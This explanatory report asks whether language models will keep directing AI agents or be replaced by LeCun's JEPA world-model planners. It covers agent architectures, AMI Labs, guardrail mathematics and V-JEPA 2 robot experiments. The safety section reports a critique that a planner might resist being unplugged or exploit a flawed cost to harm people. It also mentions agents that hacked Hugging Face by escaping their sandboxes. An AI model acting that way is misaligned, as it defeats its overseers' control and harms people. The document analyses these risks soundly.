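# Forecasts of whether language models will keep directing AI agents

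## What it means for a language model to direct an agent

An AI agent is a system that acts toward a goal with little step-by-step supervision. It might book a trip or fix a bug, while a simple chatbot would only describe how. In most agents on the market, a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads the request, picks the steps and determines when the work is finished. Some researchers expect this arrangement to end. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the startup AMI Labs, predicts that planners built on learned models of the world will take over. Robot developers and Google DeepMind are building systems that combine both approaches. Whether such forecasts come true depends a good deal on what "directing" means, and forecasters use several key words differently.

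### The parts of an agent

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's startup World Labs, starts from a description of an agent that textbooks have used for decades. An agent (a person, a robot or a program) takes an action that changes the state of the world, meaning the full description of every object, position and velocity in it. The agent never sees that state. It gets only observations, such as camera frames or the output of a program, and its next action depends on them.

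Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act. Many such models also take images as input. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to tools and running it in a loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the LLM directs its own process, from "workflows", in which programmers fix the path in advance.

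A policy is a trained network that maps observations and instructions to actions. Most robot policies start from a pretrained network, called the backbone. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy whose backbone is a vision-language model (a language model that takes images) further trained to output actions.

A planner works differently. It tries out many possible action sequences on a world model, which predicts where each would lead, and keeps the sequence with the best predicted result. "Best" requires a score, and the formula that gives the score is the objective, or cost function. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) writes the search as

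$$a^*_{t:t+H} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H}} \sum_{i=0}^{H} R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

where $a$ stands for actions, the world model supplies the future states $s$, and $R$ is the objective, here a reward to maximise. The agent executes only the first action, looks again and replans, a routine that engineers call model predictive control. The same world model can serve any $R$ without retraining. So a change of goal leaves the world model untouched. The goal is all in $R$, and someone or something has to write $R$.

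World Labs uses "planner" more broadly, for anything that outputs actions, including VLAs. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who sets goals, because an ordinary VLA runs no search and has no written objective that anyone could inspect or replace.

### Two meanings of "world model"

ABC News (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground*, quoted Li calling "world model" one of the field's most overloaded terms and LeCun calling it a buzzword in the making. Still, the definitions have a minimum in common. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives a definition that comes down to $(s, a) \to (s', o', r)$, where the model uses the present state $s$ and an action $a$ to predict the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$. The disagreement is mostly about whether a world model has to produce the observation $o'$, including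 its pixels.

In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Li requires a world model to be generative (it produces worlds with consistent geometry and physics), multimodal (it accepts inputs such as images, text and gestures) and interactive (it outputs the next state when given an action). Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a generative world model that produces a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an explainer from the French data protection authority, does not count video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models, because nobody can try a different action inside a finished clip.

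LeCun's spoken definition sounds close to Li's third requirement. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun described a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But the slides for that lecture (LeCun, *World Models*, 2026) list world simulators, generative models and video generation systems among the things a world model should not be. LeCun wants prediction "in abstract representation space" and proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

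In a JEPA one encoder turns the present frame into a list of numbers, another encoder does the same for the next frame, and a predictor learns to get from the first list to the second. The encoders can drop whatever nobody could predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver who has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the leaves on roadside trees. (Prediction would be trivially perfect if the encoders gave the same list for every frame, so training must also push the lists to carry information.)

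Neither definition includes a goal. Li suggests that a future world model might predict the agent's next action as well as the next state, but only "in the case of a given goal", so the goal would still come from outside the model.

### Four decisions, and a table to clear

In the architecture that LeCun proposed in 2022, a module called the configurator performs what Meta AI calls "executive control" by setting up all the other modules for a given task. Every agent needs an executive core like this, which determines what the agent pursues and in what order, whichever component carries out the steps. The core controls the agent's goals through four decisions: what the request means, which subgoals to pursue, what counts as success, and when to stop or refuse. Here, a component "makes" a decision if its output settles the matter, whether or not it has an inner life.

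LeCun often uses clearing a dinner table as an example of a job that any ten-year-old can do without being taught but robots cannot. Suppose a person tells a robot to clear the table without breaking anything. The table holds plates, a wine glass behind a jug, and a vase of flowers. The instruction leaves open whether to remove the vase, whether to move the glass first, and whether the job is finished when the table is bare or when the plates are in the dishwasher. It also leaves open whether the robot should carry on or fetch someone if a plate turns out to be cracked.

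*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early robot directed by a language model that calls skills from a library of 551, such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, the language model scores how likely each skill is to be a sensible next move for the instruction. A separate value function, learned by trial and error, scores how likely the skill is to work from the robot's current position. The robot multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. For example, the language model might score picking up a glass at 0.5 and picking up a plate at 0.3. If a jug is blocking the glass, the value function might score the glass at 0.2 and the plate at 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the robot reaches for the plate. Over 101 real-world tasks, this weighting nearly doubled performance compared with a language model without the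 value function.

In SayCan, the language model interprets the request and picks the subgoals, though the value function can in effect veto one. The language model also ends the job by choosing "done". Its scores depend only on the instruction and the skills already chosen, so it scores "done" without information about what is on the table. Newer agents get feedback at each step, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* says the LLM should recognise when the work is complete and, if something fails, halt and hand control back to the user.

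**A VLA on its own** takes in the sentence and the camera frames and outputs arm movements. One network settles all four questions implicitly. Whether it leaves the vase in place depends on its training examples, and "without breaking anything" affects its movements only to the extent that training tied those words to gentle handling. Some VLAs make part of this visible. With its thinking mode on, the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) first writes out its subgoals as short steps, turning "sorting clothes" into something like "move gripper to the left", and then maps each step to motion. Google DeepMind found that this improved progress on multi-step tasks.

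*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested how much the choice between these designs matters by keeping the VLA fixed and changing the layer above it. Alone, the VLA π0.5 succeeded on 12.8% of tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered manipulation tasks. When a vision-language model chose the steps, π0.5 succeeded on 44.3% to 53.3%, depending on which of nine models was used. The choice of model mattered most on the two sets of tasks that required a new breakdown into steps, where π0.5 alone succeeded on 1%. This is one benchmark, but the VLA was the same throughout, so the gain came from the layer that chose and checked the steps.

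**A planner that minimises an objective over a world model.** *LaLa-World* (2026) describes almost this household scene, a cup that has to go from a hand onto a table without touching nearby objects. The planner receives an observation of the start and another of the goal, and selects the actions whose imagined outcome comes closest to the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) spells out what "closest" can mean. A JEPA encoder turns the goal photograph into 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the basic cost is the average squared difference between those numbers and the predicted ones:

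$$c = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2}{256 \times 1280}$$

where $\hat{z}$ stands for all the predicted numbers and $z_{\text{goal}}$ for those of the photograph.

Whoever took the photograph decided that the vase stays and defined success as a match with the picture. The planner chooses only the route. It will find one that gets the glass off the table, but a glass in pieces on the floor, outside the frame, adds nothing to this cost. Someone must add a second term to rule that out. LeCun's diagrams provide for such a term, with "guardrail" costs that apply at every predicted step alongside a task cost on the final state. They also show planning at several levels, where each level hands subgoals to the one below (getting to Paris becomes getting to the airport, which becomes finding a taxi). In that design, a planner would choose subgoals as well as the route.

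It is harder to say where the request itself fits in LeCun's architecture. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the architecture, splits the cost into a part that the designers hard-wire and a trainable "critic" that predicts that part's future values. The configurator would have to turn "clear the table" into a task cost, but in 2022 Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems.

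**A language model that writes the objective.** *CoRAL* (2026) uses an LLM to fill that gap. The prompt tells the model it is an expert in optimal control and asks only for a cost function in code. The function must add up weighted terms for distance to the goal or subgoal and for control effort, plus contact, alignment and force where they matter. If the job has phases, such as pushing an object and then picking it up, the model must infer the subgoals and compute a score for progress through them. A sampling planner then searches for movements that keep the total low. For the table, the LLM could put a heavy penalty on force against glass and include no term for the vase. The planner controls every motion of the arm, but the LLM has already decided what the request means, which subgoals to pursue and what counts as success. A cost function ranks movements but doesn't specify when the robot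 should stop and fetch a person, so designers have to set those limits or put the LLM back in the loop.

| Decision | LLM calls skills | VLA alone | Planner with a given objective | LLM writes the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the request means | LLM | VLA, implicitly | The person who supplies the goal | LLM |
| Which subgoals | LLM, weighted by feasibility | VLA, sometimes in written steps | Planner | LLM for phases, planner for movements |
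| What counts as success | LLM | VLA, implicitly | The person who supplies the goal | LLM, through the formula |
| When to stop or refuse | LLM, within programmed limits | VLA, or an outside limit | Designers, through guardrails and limits | Designers, unless the LLM stays in the loop |

### Backbones and training grounds

One confusion in the forecasts is between the network that supplies a policy's backbone and the network that sets its goals. World Labs notes that several robotics labs have used a pretrained video model as the backbone of a policy that predicts the future and the robot's actions together, called a world action model, or WAM. Suppose a company replaces the VLA in its table-clearing robot with a WAM but keeps the language model that sends down instructions such as "pick up the glass". The WAM now moves the arm, but the language model makes the same four decisions as before.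 A prediction that video backbones will beat language backbones may therefore well be right without any change to the executive core. Conversely, a VLA with a language backbone can take its orders from a human operator.

The other confusion is between a world model that an agent learned in and one that it uses to make decisions. Ha and Schmidhuber, whose work Zidan and colleagues credit with reviving the idea, showed that an agent can train entirely inside simulations that its own networks generate. Google DeepMind has since trained a language-model agent inside Genie 3. Once deployed, an agent trained this way may turn observations into actions without searching through predicted futures, and it can run without the simulator. A planner like the one in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* uses its world model for every decision. A company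 could truthfully advertise either one as "powered by world models". A simple check is to switch off the world model while the agent is running. If the agent carries on as before, it used the world model only for training.

### A question that someone could check

The industry's own definitions are no help in testing the forecasts. OpenAI makes it part of the meaning of "agent" that an LLM manages the work, and Anthropic's definition does much the same, so on those terms a planner could never replace the language model in an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, use criteria that a planner could also meet: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals through subgoals, the power to change the environment, and generality. They documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that nearly all depended on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. That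 gives a baseline, and five years is a reasonable horizon for forecasts that name no date of their own:

> On 31 December 2030, will a language model make at least three of the four decisions in more than half of the 30 most widely used general-purpose agents?

The Index covers chat, browser and enterprise agents but not robots, so robots need a separate count, limited to models on sale that accept new tasks in plain words. An LLM that writes the planner's objective counts as making the decisions that the objective settles. A vision-language-action model (VLA) acting alone goes in a separate column, whatever its backbone. LeCun's side wins only if a planner with a learned world model makes three of the four decisions in more than half of the agents, so language models could lose their majority without his side winning. The planner with the goal photograph makes only one of the four decisions,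 so it doesn't count towards his side's total.

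## LeCun's prediction and the objective-driven design of AMI Labs

LeCun gave a timeline for his forecast in January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. When an audience member asked where AI would be in five years, he gave large language models (LLMs) a remaining shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, according to the Forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*. His next sentence is garbled in the transcript, but it seems to narrow the claim to using them as "the central component of any AI system". Later in the session he said, without that qualification, that LLMs were "not going to be with us five years from now" and that "objective-driven" systems, which search for an output that meets a stated objective, would replace them.

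If every assistant in 2030 still contains an LLM but a planner directs it, the qualified forecast comes true and the unqualified one fails. The qualified forecast is about which component directs the assistant, and it is the fairer one to hold LeCun to.

### When the forecast falls due

LeCun's Davos forecast of three to five years gives a range of January 2028 to January 2030. *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), a copy of an April 2025 Newsweek interview, reports his belief that LLMs will be "largely obsolete within five years", or by April 2030. That wording is Newsweek's paraphrase. In the interview's direct quotes, LeCun promises a better paradigm only "if we can make this work within three to five years", and he attached much the same condition at Davos.

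For the forecast to come true, JEPA-style systems have to work by about 2030, and the industry then has to switch to them almost at once. LeCun argues at length that the systems will work but gives little argument for such a quick switch. His timeline was longer in 2022, when he expected designing and training world models to be the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades".

Several of LeCun's 2026 statements criticise LLMs without predicting whether they will keep directing agents. At Davos in January, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris audience in July that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Both judgements could be correct in 2030 even if LLMs still direct nearly every agent on the market.

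LeCun narrowed his claim most in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. The venue was friendly, since the article describes AMI Labs as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta. He exempted coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is the "substrate of reasoning", but said LLMs are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. He also gave language a permanent role, saying it "will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". He set no deadline in the interview. The Davos forecast covered "any AI system", so it included agents that write software, which the newer claim excludes.

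January 2030 should remain the deadline for LeCun's forecast. If he says "five years" again in a later interview, that should count as a separate forecast, because the deadline would never arrive if he could reset it each time. The test proposed in the first section allows eleven extra months, until 31 December 2030.

### Why LeCun expects LLMs to lose the role

LeCun's argument rests partly on data. At Davos he estimated that a large LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or close to 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has also taken in roughly 10^14 bytes. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. The arithmetic is correct, but many LLMs now train on images too, and an agent may not need human-level intelligence to book a trip.

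LeCun's other argument is closer to the question of what directs an agent. He told Gamble that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that reasoning is a search through such predictions. In his view, an LLM just produces the next token, and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, is a very inefficient way to approximate reasoning. This is a weaker criticism than saying chain-of-thought can't work, and an inefficient method that works can stay in use for a long time.

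The 2022 paper makes a bolder claim, that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible". This is no longer true in the everyday sense of "goal", since people now give LLM agents new goals in a sentence. But LeCun meant "goal" more strictly, as a formula that the system searches for ways to satisfy. An ordinary LLM still has no such formula, and his design is meant to supply one.

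### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and set up Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. According to Sacra's *AMI Labs*, the company announced a $1.03 billion seed round on 10 March 2026. The round valued the company at about $4.5 billion including the new money, so the investors bought roughly 23% of it. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek also took part.

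On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. Apart from safety, these are the abilities LeCun said at Davos that LLMs lack. The company lists its fields as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics, healthcare "and beyond". The list doesn't name the chat, browser and enterprise agents that the AI Agent Index counts, so AMI might leave the present market for agents to LLMs even if it is very successful.

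AMI promises open publications and open-source software but has disclosed little about products. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and not publicly discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI's first official partner is Nabla, a French startup that makes software for doctors. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, the aim is to simulate operational complexity and reduce cognitive load in busy healthcare settings. Alex LeBrun runs both companies, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

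The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* adds that nobody expects AMI to have a product to sell for around five years. The company was founded in late 2025, so that means late 2030, most of a year after LeCun's Davos deadline. For his forecast to come true on time, AMI would have to beat that schedule or someone else would have to succeed sooner.

### The 2022 design

LeCun (2022) laid out the full architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, three years before AMI existed. He called it a position paper and warned that making the architecture work would probably take many years. The table-clearing robot from the first section can illustrate the architecture's modules.

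The perception module turns the camera frames into a state, a list of numbers that describes the table. The world model makes predictions and also estimates what the camera can't see, such as the part of the wine glass behind the jug. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states.

The cost module reduces any state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". Neither training nor outsiders may alter its hard-wired half, the *intrinsic cost*. It might assign a high cost to excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery, and a low cost to happy people nearby. The other half is the trainable *critic*. In the simplest version, it takes an old state $s_\tau$ from memory together with the intrinsic cost $IC$ that the agent recorded a time $\delta$ later, and training adjusts the critic's output $TC$ to shrink the gap between them:

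$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

A critic with enough practice could give a high cost to a glass at the table's edge before the glass falls.

The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Planning is the same search as in the first section, with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The actor solves

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]) \quad \text{where} \quad s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$$

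where $C$ is the cost module's score for a state and $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model. LeCun makes every module differentiable, which means the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total and then nudge all the actions in the right direction. Where the costs jump about too much for that, it can fall back on other search methods.

LeCun argues that an objective is easier to write than a complete behaviour and works better when something unexpected happens. If the jug isn't where a programmer assumed it would be, a scripted movement fails, while a planner can look for another way to meet the objective.

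Planning like this is slow, and the agent's single world model can handle only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a second mode, in which a policy trained to imitate the planner's choices acts directly from the present state, without using the world model or the cost. He compares this mode to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1", and planning to the deliberate "System 2".

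### Penalties and constraints

LeCun makes a strong safety claim for objective-driven systems. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes to hard-wire objectives so that the system "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". Whether that is true depends on how the guardrail enters the mathematics. In the 2022 paper the cost of a state is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

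The $IC_i$ are the terms of the intrinsic cost, the $TC_j$ are the terms of the critic, and the configurator sets their weights, $u_i$ and $v_j$. A guardrail in this formula is a penalty that the planner adds to the other terms. Meta AI described guardrails this way in 2022, when it listed "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" and damage to the agent among the causes of discomfort.

Suppose the agent has to clear four plates, the jug and the wine glass from the table. The task cost of a state is the number of items still there, and the planner looks three steps ahead. The guardrail term is 1 for a step in which the world model predicts that the glass will break, and 0 otherwise. The actor compares three plans: sweeping everything onto a tray, clearing the items carefully, and waiting.

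| Plan | Left after steps 1, 2, 3 | Task cost | Predicted breakages | Total, penalty 5 | Total, penalty 10 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | **7** | 12 | Ruled out |
| Clear carefully | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | **9** | **9** |
| Wait | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a penalty of 5 for breaking the glass, the robot sweeps the table and breaks the glass, because the time saved is worth 7. With a penalty of 10, it clears the table carefully. But if guests arrive early and the configurator triples the weight on the task, the robot sweeps again, because the total for sweeping is now 3 × 2 + 10 = 16, lower than the 27 for careful clearing. If the task weight has no upper limit, no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

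A hard constraint works differently. The planner minimises the task cost only over plans that satisfy

$$g(s[t]) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $g$ is the guardrail term. The sweep is out whatever the weights are. If every active plan breaks the rule, the robot waits, which also gives designers a way to settle when it should stop. This is the version that would justify LeCun's "cannot". AMI's website describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", and "subject to" is how mathematicians introduce a constraint, but the page gives no formula.

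Moving from the penalty to the constraint would require a different search method or a separate check on the finished plan, because the actor's main search method needs costs that change smoothly, and a rule that simply excludes plans gives it no slope to follow. The configurator is also an obstacle, because it could switch off a guardrail by setting its weight to zero. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost stay immutable, yet he lets the configurator change the weights on its terms. He saw part of this danger, and warned that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost might make the agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails".

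### Who sets the goals

LeCun told Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, "We set their goals." This is true of the intrinsic cost, which the designers write. But that cost contains only standing drives and limits. It must stay fixed for the robot's lifetime, so the designers cannot write a task such as "clear this table and leave the vase" into it.

LeCun thinks the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost for each one. He leaves how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals "open for future investigation", and calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

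Planning at several levels is a partial answer. A planner can produce its own subgoals once it has an objective for the whole task, but something else still has to supply that objective.

If language is to be the "interface to a system that thinks", something has to translate people's requests into that cost function, and an LLM is the obvious candidate. In CoRAL, described in the first section, an LLM already writes a cost function for a planner.

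In an agent designed this way, the LLM would decide what the request means and what counts as success, the planner would choose the subgoals, and the designers' guardrails would determine when to stop. Neither the LLM nor the planner would make three of the four decisions, so LeCun could be right about the architecture and his side would still not win the count. It would win only if the configurator, the module LeCun specified least, interpreted requests itself.

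### Is it safe by design?

LeCun made the fair point at Davos that LLMs' good behaviour comes from training, and that a prompt far enough from the training examples can undo it. A guardrail inside the planner's search applies to every plan, however someone words the request. A hostile user might still trick the translator into writing a bad task cost, but the planner would have to stay within the guardrails while pursuing it. This is an advantage for hazards that a sensor can measure, such as force on a gripper or pressure in a boiler, and it suits the industrial customers AMI has in mind.

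The advantage disappears in the fast mode. A policy trained to imitate the planner acts without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail checks its choices. Its safety depends on training, which is what LeCun objects to in LLMs. Engineers could check every fast action against the guardrail first, but the system would lose some of its speed.

Even in the planning mode, the constraint applies to *predicted* states. If the world model wrongly predicts that the sweep will miss the glass, the predicted breakages drop to 0, the plan passes the hard constraint with a total of 2, and the robot chooses it over careful clearing, which totals 9. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because a planner that compares thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest total will tend to choose plans whose dangers the model has underestimated.

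LeCun lists many reasons why predictions go wrong, including chance, chaos, hidden objects, poor sensors and too little training data. He proposes predicting several futures for each plan and choosing actions with a low average cost, or with both a low average and a low spread. With four possible outcomes per step, ten steps give 4^10 futures, or about a million, so the planner can only sample some of them. A constraint that holds in every sampled future is therefore useful evidence of safety, but far from a guarantee. If a plan has a 1% chance of breaking a glass and the planner samples 20 futures, there is about an 82% chance (0.99^20) that the glass doesn't break in any of them.

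JEPA adds its own difficulty, because a guardrail can only use the detail that the encoders keep. The encoders can safely drop roadside leaves, whose movements are hard to predict. A toddler's sudden movements near the table are also hard to predict, so the encoders might drop them too, even though the guardrail matters most there.

All of this assumes that the designers wrote down the right objective. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this kind, argued in a critique of the 2022 paper that nobody knows how to do that. He began with the drives that LeCun proposed for the intrinsic cost, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that incurs a cost whenever its battery runs low has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, a pattern that safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes wrote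 that deleting those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

As a counterweight, LeCun proposes a set of social drives, including a low cost for "perceiving joy in nearby humans". No sensor detects joy, so Byrnes had to guess at the implementation. In his version, people label videos of the robot's surroundings, and engineers train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. He then described a capable agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it. The frozen network might assign this a very low cost. Byrnes offered the case as an illustration and did not forecast that it would happen. He argues that the network has to evaluate situations unlike anything in its training data, and that the critic,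 which estimates future costs, has to do the same for plans nobody has tried. The planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find the errors in both.

Immutability doesn't help here, because it preserves a bad cost as well as a good one. The cost also takes as input the states that the perception module produces. If that module keeps learning, the numbers that once represented "smiling person" may come to represent something else, and someone would then have to update the cost, even though it is meant to be immutable.

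Critics of the design disagree about how serious its problems are. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might fix them. Byrnes thought it was easy to make the proposal less bad, and he saw a benefit in keeping the world model and the critic as separate parts that engineers can locate. But he knew of no version, including his own, that gave strong reason to expect a safe result. Another discussion, *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, raises the possibility of the trained modules developing their own objectives, which Byrnes considered unlikely in such a system.

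LeCun's public replies mostly address a cruder objection than Byrnes's, that designers will forget the guardrails. When an interviewer brought up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that takes over the world to make paper clips, LeCun answered that leaving out guardrails would be "extremely stupid", like building a very powerful car without brakes. Byrnes assumed that designers would remember the guardrails and asked what exactly they should write. In the same interview, carried by AIPressRoom, LeCun acknowledged that objective-driven AI had not yet been demonstrated.

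Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun also compares AI safety to aviation safety, which came from careful engineering and regulation. This position is more defensible than safety "by construction", but it differs from it because aircraft became safe over decades of failures and repairs. TIME added an editor's note to his interview pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the process.

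LeCun's most recent reply is in tension with his own case. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he is right, developers can put hard limits around an LLM agent too, and better sandboxes would have prevented the incident without any change of architecture. An agent that does exactly what someone asked, with results that nobody wanted, is also the failure Byrnes expects from a planner with a badly written cost function.

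## Experiments with robots that plan using JEPA world models

The closest thing to a demonstration of LeCun's objective-driven design is a robot experiment from his time at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2* (June 2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, gave a planner a photograph of the result they wanted and had it work out the movements of a robot arm. Researchers have since built smaller and faster planners of this kind, and some that need fewer photographs. LeCun and two colleagues have also proved under what conditions a JEPA's training target recovers the true state of the world. This work is good evidence on whether JEPA planners can plan, but much weaker evidence on whether they can direct an agent, because the researchers supplied the goals.

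### From internet video to a robot arm

The Meta team trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, it used more than a million hours of video, much of it from YouTube, and hid patches of each clip. An encoder with up to a billion parameters turned the visible patches into numbers, and a predictor learned to estimate the encoder's numbers for the hidden ones. The clips included no robot commands, so after this stage the model could fill in gaps in a video but couldn't predict what would happen if a gripper moved left.

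The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people steer a table-top Franka arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Given the current frame, the arm's position and an action, the predictor learned to estimate the encoder's numbers for the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team used no labels for tasks or success. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

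To choose a movement, the robot goes through this loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal photograph into two sets of numbers, $z_k$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate action sequences at random.
3. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead, and the planner measures how far that is from the goal.
4. The planner keeps the closest candidates, draws new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
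5. The robot executes the first action of the resulting sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

The distance in step 3 is the planner's whole objective:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s_k$ is the arm's present position, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. With these settings, the planner looks at 8,000 candidates before each movement, which takes 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

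In the timed tests $T$ was 1, so each planned sequence was one action long, and the team capped an action at about 13 cm. The robot kept choosing the small movement that should make the camera view look most like the photograph, rather than planning a route several movements ahead.

### Results and baselines

Assran and colleagues tested the planner without further training on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in the Droid data. They compared it with two baselines. Octo is a VLA trained on more than a million robot recordings, which the team trained further on Droid. Cosmos is Nvidia's video-generation model, which the team ran in the same planning loop. They ran ten trials per task in each lab and tested Cosmos only in the second.

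| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
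| Computing time per action | 16 seconds | – | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The planner clearly beat Octo on most tasks that involved handling an object, after training on only about 23,000 robot recordings. That supports LeCun's view that a model can learn most of what it needs by watching. But Octo dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how the planner would compare with newer VLAs such as π0.5. The comparison with Cosmos partly reflects speed, since Cosmos was so slow that the team had it evaluate only a tenth as many candidates per round.

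The robot picked up a box and placed it somewhere in 65% of trials but managed a plain grasp in only 25%, even though the longer task includes grasping the box. The two tests can't have been equally hard, so I wouldn't conclude much from differences between rows.

For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three photographs: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked toward the first photograph for four actions, the second for ten and the last for four, moving on to the next whether or not it had succeeded. At 16 seconds each, the 18 actions take almost five minutes to compute, while with Cosmos they would take over an hour.

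So the researchers decided what the task was, which subgoals to pursue and what the finished scene should look like, and their schedule determined when to stop. The planner chose every movement of the arm but made none of these four decisions, which define an agent's executive core. Assran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling language a more natural way to give robots goals and leaving it to future work. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout.

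### One photograph instead of three

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the V-JEPA 2-AC planner succeeded in 0% of real pick-and-place trials when it had only the final photograph, without the extra ones. The trouble is that a necessary step can make the scene look less like the goal. For example, if the cup has to end up on the right, the arm may first have to move left to fetch it. A planner that always reduces the difference between the scene and the goal can move right without the cup and get stuck.

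To fix this, that paper adds a second planner above the first. The second planner uses a world model that predicts over longer stretches of time, and it searches for a few large "macro actions" that lead to the scene in the final photograph. The lower planner then only has to find movements for each stretch. With both planners, the robot succeeded in 70% of trials when given a single photograph. Across the paper's tests, planning at two levels also needed up to three times less computing.

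The planner now chooses its own subgoals, which is one of the four decisions. This is progress toward what LeCun forecast, but the subgoals are still small, such as where the arm and the cup should be a few seconds from now.

*H-JEPA* (October 2026) trains the levels together, so that the upper ones learn to drop details that change too fast to predict. Its planner did better than a single-level planner and used less computing. However, the test on real-robot data used recorded Droid videos, and no robot carried out the plans. The paper lists control of a physical robot as the next step, and goals "specified in words rather than as target observations" as a broader direction.

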